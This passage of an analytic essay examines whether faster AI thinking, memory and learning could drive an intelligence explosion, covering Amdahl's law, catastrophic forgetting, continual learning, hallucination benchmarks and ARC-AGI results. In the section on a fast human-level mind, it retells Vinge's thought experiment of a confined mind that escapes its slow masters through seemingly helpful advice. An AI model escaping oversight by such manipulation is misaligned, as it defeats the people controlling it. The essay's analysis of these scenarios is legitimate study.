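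Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argue that people don't think much faster than they talk. If they did, comparing a machine's writing with human speech would overstate the machine's advantage. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* reports their finding that human information processing tops out at around 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion, according to Scientific American. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so ordinary speech comes to about 12 bits a second, which is close to their limit. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics gives a higher figure, putting perception and behavior at under 50 bits a second. Even at 50, people would think only about four times as fast as they talk, and the leading models would still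 be five to seven times faster. However, these figures count only what people demonstrably take in or choose to do, which leaves out a lot of the brain's work.

Running more copies gets more work done but doesn't make any one train of thought faster. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort could together produce thousands of times as much text as one agent, but no single agent reached its next step sooner. Hardware tests also have to distinguish the speed of one session from the total output of a system serving many users. *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported the speed of one session on a large Nvidia system.

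Copies of an AI can speed up work that splits into independent parts, but they help little when each step depends on the one before. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which the nonprofit METR tracks what AI agents can do, gives the example of a thousand math problems that take an hour each. Together they amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand solvers could finish them all in an hour. Debugging a complex program is harder to divide, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many problems are inherently sequential, including the prediction of some physical systems, where each state has to be worked out from the previous one.

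Developers can sometimes use parallel computation to increase serial speed. OpenAI describes speculative decoding, in which a small model quickly predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the predictions are right, the main model moves several tokens ahead in the time it normally takes for one. The gain depends on how often the small model predicts correctly, so it is greatest where the text is easy to predict.

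### How long the work takes

An agent that writes quickly doesn't always finish its work quickly. METR says its agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete successfully, which is much less than twentyfold. An agent has to wait while its programs run, and it may write thousands of tokens of private reasoning that a person would skip. Part of the agents' lead comes from taking fewer actions than people rather than from writing faster, because they often get a piece of code right on the first try and need to look up less.

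Even "several times" probably overstates the lead over an experienced employee. METR's timings come from skilled professionals who are new to the code they work on, and someone who already knew the code would finish sooner.

METR's best-known number, the time horizon, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it completes them. A model has a two-hour time horizon if METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself might need twenty minutes. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they are a poor guide to the multiday jobs that agents now complete.

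Output speed alone is a poor predictor of how quickly a model finishes a task. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces 139 tokens a second at maximum effort, against 94 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Sonnet takes about 31 minutes per task on the firm's index of tests, while Opus takes 25. Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer in the firm's later table, takes over 41 minutes per task. A more capable model may save time by making fewer mistakes, or take longer because it thinks for longer.

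### A human mind run fast

Suppose engineers solved all this and built what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that only runs faster. He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, though he found it hard to describe.

Vinge considers even the weak kind formidable. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years of planning for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. But Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the prisoner.

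Vinge used the example of a dog's mind run at high speed to question whether speed alone could produce strong superhumanity. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of the dog's experience would pass in about nine hours. He allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

People seem to be in a better position than the dog. Human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years, during which people went from the first farms to computer chips. Human brains could evidently find most of the knowledge this took, given enough time, so a faster human mind might find the next part sooner. But that progress also involved billions of people and many trials in the real world, which speeding up one mind doesn't supply.

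In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines simulated people who live in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the people and their surroundings by the same factor, they can't tell from inside the simulation, because their thoughts stay in step with their clocks. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down. People outside see the simulated society speed up. For a while they can record it and play it back in slow motion, but eventually they can't follow it at all.

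Hutter concludes that a speed explosion isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a player who had found the perfect strategy couldn't play better by thinking faster. Extra computing power also doesn't make individuals smarter if it is used to add more of them. A larger society may produce more inventions per year and might even count as more intelligent as a whole, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality.

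A speed-up can matter even if nobody inside the simulation notices it. If the simulated people needed a century of their own time to discover a cure, and that century took one year outside, patients outside would get the cure after one year.

Hutter's uniform speed-up also needs simulated surroundings, since a cell culture in a real laboratory grows at the same rate however fast a machine thinks. He separately considers the case where only the agent speeds up. It can then think longer about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but it gets less information for each hour of its own thinking. To a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person, an eight-hour experiment lasts more than a month. In Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Zheng and Meister say that even people need their 10 bits a second only in the worst situations, because their environment mostly changes more slowly.

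### Steps that can't be hurried

How much this waiting matters depends on how much of a job is thinking. The standard way to calculate it is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to find how much a program gains from extra processors. It works for any job whose steps follow one after another. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes to steps that become *s* times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

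1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

A 100-day project might consist of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results. If the thinking runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days. The waiting still takes 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9.2 times faster. Speeding up the thinking further can save at most another 0.9 days, so the project will always take at least 10 days and can never be more than 10 times faster.

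| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once researchers think fairly fast, the share of their time spent thinking therefore matters more than how fast they think. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers a thousand times faster would speed up AI progress about fiftyfold. If Amdahl's law applies, this implies that only about 2 percent of research time goes to anything other than thinking. That seems low for a field that runs so many experiments, though Yudkowsky may have expected fast researchers to change how they work.

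Laboratory science gains much less from faster thinking. A biology project might take 40 days of reading, planning and analysis and 60 days of growing cells and running tests. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from 100 days to just over 60, a speedup of 1.7. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version of Amdahl's law in which every step has its own speedup. Each step's share of the original time is divided by its speedup, and the overall speedup is one over the sum of the results. If robots also double the speed of the lab work, the project takes about 30 days and the speedup rises to 3.3. Doubling the lab speed again would then help far more than another thousandfold increase in thinking speed. Robots can work through the night, but they can't make cells divide much faster, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years.

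A training run is a different kind of wait because it consists of computation, so more or better chips can shorten it up to a point. Many chips can share the work of a single adjustment to the weights, but the adjustments must happen in sequence because each starts from the weights the last one produced. If a team spends one week on planning and code and three weeks on a training run, infinitely fast researchers would cut the cycle from four weeks to three. AI researchers running on the same chips could even slow the training run by using some of the chips' capacity.

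Small experiments leave more room for a faster model to speed up research. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is moving them toward several rounds in a workday. If so, much of the night was probably spent on the model's own work or on waiting for someone to look at the results.

Much of the time METR spends testing a model does not depend on how fast the model thinks. To measure one model, METR launches about a thousand runs, which should take around a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. If the runs finished instantly and nothing else changed, a one-week evaluation would still take six days.

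People can also automate some of those checks, which increases the share of the work that can speed up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI-written chip designs, calculates that a twentyfold speedup in a step that takes 20 percent of the time makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. But it presents this as a warning against careless extrapolation and adds that "real workflows are not serial." A scientist can plan the next experiment while the current one runs. If the 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting overlapped completely, the project would take 90 days before any speedup. It would still take at least 10 days however fast the thinking became, so the greatest possible speedup would be ninefold.

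The step that can't be hurried may also be one that a person has to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work in which agents handle the routine parts and people handle whatever is new. Adding agents doesn't speed up the new parts. The paper also discusses Gustafson's law. People with more processors, or more agents, often take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. That would increase how much gets done in a year, but according to the paper the extra work would be mostly routine.

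Using a discovery also takes time. Finney (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, thought that new ideas might come out of the labs far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could while others hung back. This lag would slow the effects of an intelligence explosion on most people's lives more than it slowed the explosion itself, because a lab can use its own discoveries without waiting for others to adopt them.

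### Fewer and better experiments

Amdahl's law may understate the gain from faster thinking, because it assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. A researcher with a month of thinking time between experiments could notice that one of them is redundant, or design a single test that replaces five. Hutter's analysis supports this, since a faster agent with the same information should make better decisions.

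Using the extra thought to reduce waiting could have a large effect. In the 100-day project, thinking 100 times faster gives a speedup of 9.2. If the extra thought also halves the waiting, from 10 days to 5, the speedup is about 17. If it removes nine-tenths of the waiting, the speedup is about 53, and the maximum speedup rises from 10 to 100. Past a certain point, a fast thinker gains more by cutting out experiments than by thinking even faster.

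But thinking can replace only a limited number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 equally likely explanations is correct, and that each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average, while choosing each experiment to rule out half the remaining explanations takes ten. No amount of thinking can reliably reduce that to nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Hutter suspected such a limit when he wrote that there might be only so much an agent can do with a limited amount of information.

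If the researcher numbers the explanations in binary and each experiment tests one digit, all ten experiments can run at the same time, in one round instead of ten. This is about the largest time saving the reply can support, because the round still takes as long as its slowest experiment.

Real research is usually further from this ideal. A test that rules out half the possibilities may not exist or may cost too much, and researchers have to repeat experiments when the results are noisy. The calculation also assumes that the right explanation is already on the list. If it isn't, researchers may learn this only from a result that fits none of the 1,024, and then have to plan another round of experiments.

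## Retention: keeping and recalling what has been learned

A machine that thinks fast but loses its results has to work them out again, which wastes some of its speed. Retention includes *capacity* (how much a mind can hold), *durability* (how well a piece of knowledge survives further learning) and *recall* (whether the right piece comes to mind when it is needed). A doctor may have room for thousands more papers and still forget the ones she read last year. She may also fail to think of a relevant paper while she is with a patient, even though she would recognize it as soon as a colleague mentioned it.

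### How much a brain and a model hold

Thomas Landauer's *How Much do People Remember?* (1986) gives a well-known estimate of human memory capacity, about a billion bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an article on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, explains that Landauer measured how much people actually retain rather than counting parts of the brain. Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives far larger figures, because the brain has between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion of them and each might hold a few bits. But the brain is highly redundant, so many of those synapses may add nothing to memory.

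Landauer's figure of a billion bits looks plausible beside other estimates of human limits. Spread over the waking hours of seventy years, it is about 0.7 bits a second, less than a tenth of the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for human thought. Divided among the ten million statements that Good thought a person could learn in a lifetime, it is a hundred bits per statement, or about twenty words of English.

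Researchers can measure the capacity of a neural network more directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a full sequence carried 704. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The better it predicts them, the fewer bits it takes to encode them using the model, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

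Other tests give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also found about 2 bits, in a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model, and considers this a lower bound. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels.

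At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Landauer's billion bits is 125 megabytes, so the model would hold 3,600 times as much. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, it would hold 800 times as much. This extrapolates far beyond the capacity tests, whose models had at most about twenty million weights.

The two numbers also measure different things. Landauer estimated what people keep from ordinary experience, much of which they meet only once. Morris and colleagues measured the most a network could store of meaningless strings after a million training steps, each on 2,048 sequences. With a dataset of a million sequences, the network saw each one about two thousand times. A person wouldn't hear the same conversation that often, though they would also find meaningless strings very hard to memorize.

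The machine's lead disappears when its hardware storage is compared with the brain's. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 16 trillion bits, and even the lowest estimate of the brain's synapse count, at a few bits per synapse, gives a larger total. The ratio of 3,600 is therefore weak evidence of how much more knowledge a machine has. Tests of factual knowledge are better evidence, and they show that the leading models cover more fields than any one person could.

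### Weights, context and files

A deployed AI system keeps knowledge in its weights, in its context window and in external files. Each of these loses something different.

A model's weights last as long as the file that contains them, but training discards most of the detail in the text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the size of that text. Its weights contain nothing about events after training.

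The context window preserves exact wording, but only temporarily. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), an essay from Baseten's research lab, notes that the data a model keeps for its context grows with every token and soon takes up more memory than the weights. When the window fills, the agent typically writes a summary, continues from that, and loses whatever the summary omits. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, compares these summaries to the memory files that agents write for later sessions. In both cases, a model compresses what it has learned into text for a future copy of itself.

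Files can preserve everything exactly for as long as someone keeps them. Their weakness is recall, because a file has no effect until its text enters the context window, and the agent has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of a factual knowledge test, gives the example of a question about "MCP". The abbreviation usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

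Written notes also capture results better than they capture skills. If a research team replaced every member each morning with an equally well-trained newcomer who got yesterday's notes, the team would keep its findings, but nobody would develop a feel for the equipment. An agent with fixed weights and a folder of files is in much the same position.

Notes can still help a lot. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that saved feedback from their work in an external store while their weights stayed fixed. With the store, the model Mistral Large completed some tasks that it had failed on every attempt without one, though it still failed many others. However, in *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that updating the weights as the agent works led to less forgetting and helped more with later tasks than learning through the context window. They tested this on a single adversarial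 task.

### Why new learning overwrites old

Changing the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new ruins performance on something old. A toy model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show how this happens.

1. An old task requires *a* + *b* = 2, and training has found *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.
2. A new task requires *a* + 2*b* = 8. At present the sum is 3.
3. The training algorithm changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the new task's error, so *b* moves twice as far as *a*.
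4. Training stops at *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, where the new task comes out right.
5. The old task now gives 5 instead of 2. Its error played no part in the calculation, so nothing held the weights back.

This loss was avoidable, because *a* = −4 and *b* = 6 satisfy both tasks. Training would have found these values if it had included examples of the old task along with the new one, a method called replay. But if a third task requires *a* + 3*b* = 0, no pair of values satisfies all three, so replay can't prevent forgetting.

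Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found both effects in real networks. They taught a model with two million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned new ones. The researchers then tried having a copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, and mixed these into the training. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored data. A version of the method also almost eliminated forgetting in a small public model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as it learned a language for describing computer hardware.

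Replay worked much less well on a model with little spare capacity. A model with six million weights, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without this loss. This matters in practice because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. Spare capacity is therefore valuable even to a system that already has the knowledge it needs today, because it will have to learn more later.

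Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less when the models being compared started out equally good at predicting text. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights. The larger models in that study may have forgotten more because they knew more to begin with.

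### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience after training without losing earlier knowledge. Hou and colleagues group the classical methods into four families: replay, penalties on changes to important weights, adjustments to each training step so that it interferes less with old tasks, and separate parts of the network for separate tasks. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 is instead about which kinds of training cause the least forgetting.

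Developers have two main ways to teach a trained model a new skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods by training a model with three billion weights on math, science questions and the use of software tools. For similar gains on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

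They found that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network to label each even handwritten digit with any even digit, and each odd one with any odd digit. Reinforcement learning led the network to correct answers close to those it already tended to give, while supervised training moved it toward whichever correct labels the researchers supplied. When those labels required the least change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the protection comes from making small changes, which reinforcement learning happens to do.

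Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such tests were too easy because they used narrow tasks or old datasets that a model might have seen before. They trained models that handle both images and text on five newer tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that forgetting depends on how much a model's answers change on the old tasks, and that changes on the new task are a good guide to this only if the tasks are similar. This seems right, though reinforcement learning may still forget less than supervised training. Their own method penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting without storing old data.

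Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, which isn't always available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's example answer, while the student gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. With this method, a model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medical problems, one after another, without getting worse at the earlier skills. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model lost each skill once training on the next began.

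The same researchers tested the model on new facts, using Wikipedia articles it hadn't seen about natural disasters in 2025. Indirect questions required the model to use the facts in a new way, such as by naming the countries that needed international aid that year.

| Method | Answers with every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
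| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked nearly as well as having the article available, but it took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and worked poorly on a smaller model.

A more demanding test is to write facts into the weights one at a time. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) did this with twenty invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. After learning the twentieth fact, a model trained repeatedly on a bare statement of each fact correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 percent. Versions of distillation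 with the same varied prompts reached between 13 and 31 percent, well short of the results with the Wikipedia articles, probably because the model was trained on the articles together and no fact was followed by a long series of later updates.

In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. Whether it retained the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the later ones. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 percent of questions about the first fact when the later ones came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent when they came as varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition also changed the model's weights more, which may explain part of the effect.

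Much of this forgetting may be a failure of recall. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which the model could no longer answer any question correctly. On a logarithmic scale, the probability it gave the original statement typically kept 69 percent of the increase from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact learned later. These results suggest that later training left traces of the forgotten facts in place, though they don't prove that anyone could recover them.

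Another approach leaves the main network unchanged. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes a model that has a separate memory table and stores new information in a patch on top of the table's original entries. In the group's earlier experiments, updating only the table disturbed the model's internal handling of math text by 26 percent, compared with 64 to 97 percent for a common way of training added weights.

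### What deployed systems do

None of this is yet the normal way to run a leading model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a standard sequence in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. According to Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, memory features and learning within the context window are widely used, but changing the weights after deployment is still a research topic.

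Forgetting is only one reason for this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasizes certification. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so any later update calls them into question.

*Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a forum post, argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume and could bring human-level AI sooner. The self-distillation results support this somewhat, and the twenty-fact experiment is a reason for caution. However, an intelligence explosion may not need to wait for it. A lab can save its agents' code, results and notes, and train the next model on old and new material together, so a lineage of models can retain what a single deployed model can't.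 The price is a delay between learning something and building it into the weights. (Combining what many copies have learned separately is a further problem.)

### Recalling the right fact, or admitting ignorance

Good recall includes recognizing when you don't know something. A doctor who says she doesn't know a drug's dose will look it up, but if she confidently misremembers it, she may harm the patient. When a language model states something false as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

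Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures both knowledge and hallucination, with questions from business, law, health, science and other fields. Its net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one answers the remaining 40 wrongly and the other declines them, their net scores are 20 and 60, although their accuracy is the same.

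In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had both the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that about 12 percent of its answers were wrong. When it didn't answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half the time, instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 percent. Recognizing gaps in knowledge is evidently a different ability from knowing a lot, since the most accurate model didn't have the lowest hallucination rate.

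Models have improved quickly at this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Since an earlier version of the *AA-Omniscience* results page, the top net score has risen from 44 to 67 and the top accuracy from 67 to 79 percent, even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy.

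Recall errors matter more for agents that keep notes. If an agent records a guess as a finding, the mistake stays in the file and later agents will read it as established. An AI research program could therefore lose time to a false belief from its first week, even if it retained everything.

### Whether forgetting can help

A learner that can store every example has less need to find what the examples have in common. I. J. Good saw it as a strength of human memory that it keeps meanings and drops the wording. Morris and colleagues found something similar in models trained on real text, which memorized individual passages until their capacity was full and started to predict new passages better only when the data exceeded that capacity. One theory is that a model that has run out of room must share information between examples, which forces it to learn general patterns.

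O'Neill and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can retain a sentence without understanding it. After training on a repeated statement, a model could often state the fact but not apply it. Counting answers as correct if they merely included the fact raised its score by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

But this is a better argument for learning patterns than for losing details. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, models began to generalize when they were trained on more data, not when stored information was erased. Bigger models also generally predict new text better than smaller ones trained on the same large body of text, even though they can memorize more of that training text. Stored experience can also improve learning. Fallah and colleagues had their system train repeatedly on saved records of its past work, and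 found that this replay was critical to its learning from few attempts.

Details also matter when there is no pattern to learn. A doctor who has seen a strange reaction to a drug once can't yet tell whether it was a coincidence, and if she forgets it, she will mistake the second case for the first. A machine can keep general patterns in its weights and the original record in a file, so it doesn't have to give up one for the other. But the record only helps if the machine searches for it when the second patient arrives.

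## Acquisition: learning what is known and finding what is not

A machine can acquire knowledge by learning what others already know or by discovering what nobody knows. Learning requires a source that already has the answer. Without such a source, the machine needs another way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most doctors spend years learning medicine but discover very little themselves. An intelligence explosion requires discovery, because no existing source explains how to build a machine better than the best one in existence.

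### A child's words and a model's tokens

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and children seem far more sample-efficient than language models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which reports on a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, estimates that a child hears under 100 million words by the age of 13. Developers train recent models on tens of trillions of tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, 20 trillion tokens are 15 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many as the child has heard.

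The second BabyLM paper gives a ratio of five to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the competition's first round, gives three or four. The lower range corresponds to 100 billion to a trillion words, which is too few for today's leading models.

The ratio counts only words, but children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. If the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a child awake twelve hours a day receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ bits in thirteen years. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes about 17 bits, so 20 trillion tokens come to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received about 600 times *more* data than the model. But most of what a child sees repeats what they saw a moment before, and blind children learn to talk well without sight. Sight probably helps with some words. The second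 BabyLM paper notes that children learn nouns more easily than verbs, arguably because nouns are easier to link to something they can see.

Children also inherit the results of evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, worth at most two bits each, or 750 megabytes in all. That is too small to hold a library, but it could easily hold a good learning procedure. Evolution's long search for that procedure counts as training data if we are asking what it takes to produce a speaker from nothing, but not if we are asking how much speech a newborn has to hear to learn to talk.

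The model also learns contract law, organic chemistry and more than fifty languages from its 15 trillion words, while a 13-year-old is fluent in only a language or two. A fairer test would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and check only whether it commands language as well as a child. The BabyLM competition comes close to this. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit the training text to 100 million and 10 million words. On the competition's tests of grammar, generalization and some practical language tasks, the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Much of the 150,000-fold gap therefore seems to come from how developers train models and what they want them to know, rather than from a fixed limit of neural networks. However, limiting the amount of text still lets a network train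 on the same sentences many times, which no child does.

When people have written a great deal about a subject, a model's poor sample efficiency mainly costs money. It matters much more where examples are scarce, as with a disease that has forty recorded cases or a training method that one lab tried last week. A model has to learn these from a few examples in its context window, and it may be much better at this than its sample efficiency during training suggests.

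### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who rejected the intelligence explosion in 2017, built a definition of intelligence around this kind of efficiency two years later. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account the system's *priors* (what it knew at the start), its *experience* (how much practice it got) and the *generalization difficulty* (how far the task departs from what it has met before). Without the details of how Chollet weights different tasks, the idea is roughly

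intelligence ≈ average of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by the sum of a system's prior knowledge and experience, because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can produce high skill at any task in a system that hardly generalizes. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game and both start with one unit of relevant knowledge, but one needs 9 units of experience and the other needs 99. The denominators are 10 and 100, so the first system counts as ten times as intelligent on this game.

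Chollet says that definitions of intelligence other than his own may also be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts this efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. That seems about right, and it leaves a gap in the explosion argument, since a system could learn every existing job quickly and still discover nothing.

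Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI tests, which are easy for people but hard to pass by memorizing. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into a turn-based game without telling it the rules or the goal.

Leading models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and describes models that abandoned correct hypotheses or failed to drop wrong ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent with software that let it use OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100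 percent, also with such software.

Retention explains most of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent, so some of what had looked like an inability to learn was forgetting. Under the standard conditions, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and describes it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

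The test also measures sample efficiency by counting actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra recorded the rules, positions and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. Because the games are turn-based, it could think for any length of time between moves, so this is a case of extra thought replacing trials.

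The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the action count covers only experience within the game. It leaves out the trillions of tokens Astra learned from beforehand, which Chollet's formula would include in the denominator. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience, but they have encountered far fewer words. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize says the result doesn't make Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules. In small worlds like these, the best models now learn about as efficiently as people, and often more efficiently.

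AI agents can learn the rules of a game without any change to their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that runs an openly available model on limited hardware with no internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The entry scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winning score in this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest was 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier.

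### Rewards that a program can check

A model that learns to predict human writing learns mostly what people already know. To go further, developers use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One round might go like this:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests.
2. The model writes 16 attempts.
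3. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If four of sixteen attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works best on problems the model can sometimes solve. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a 63 percent chance in 1,000, which is a practical number when each attempt is easy to check.

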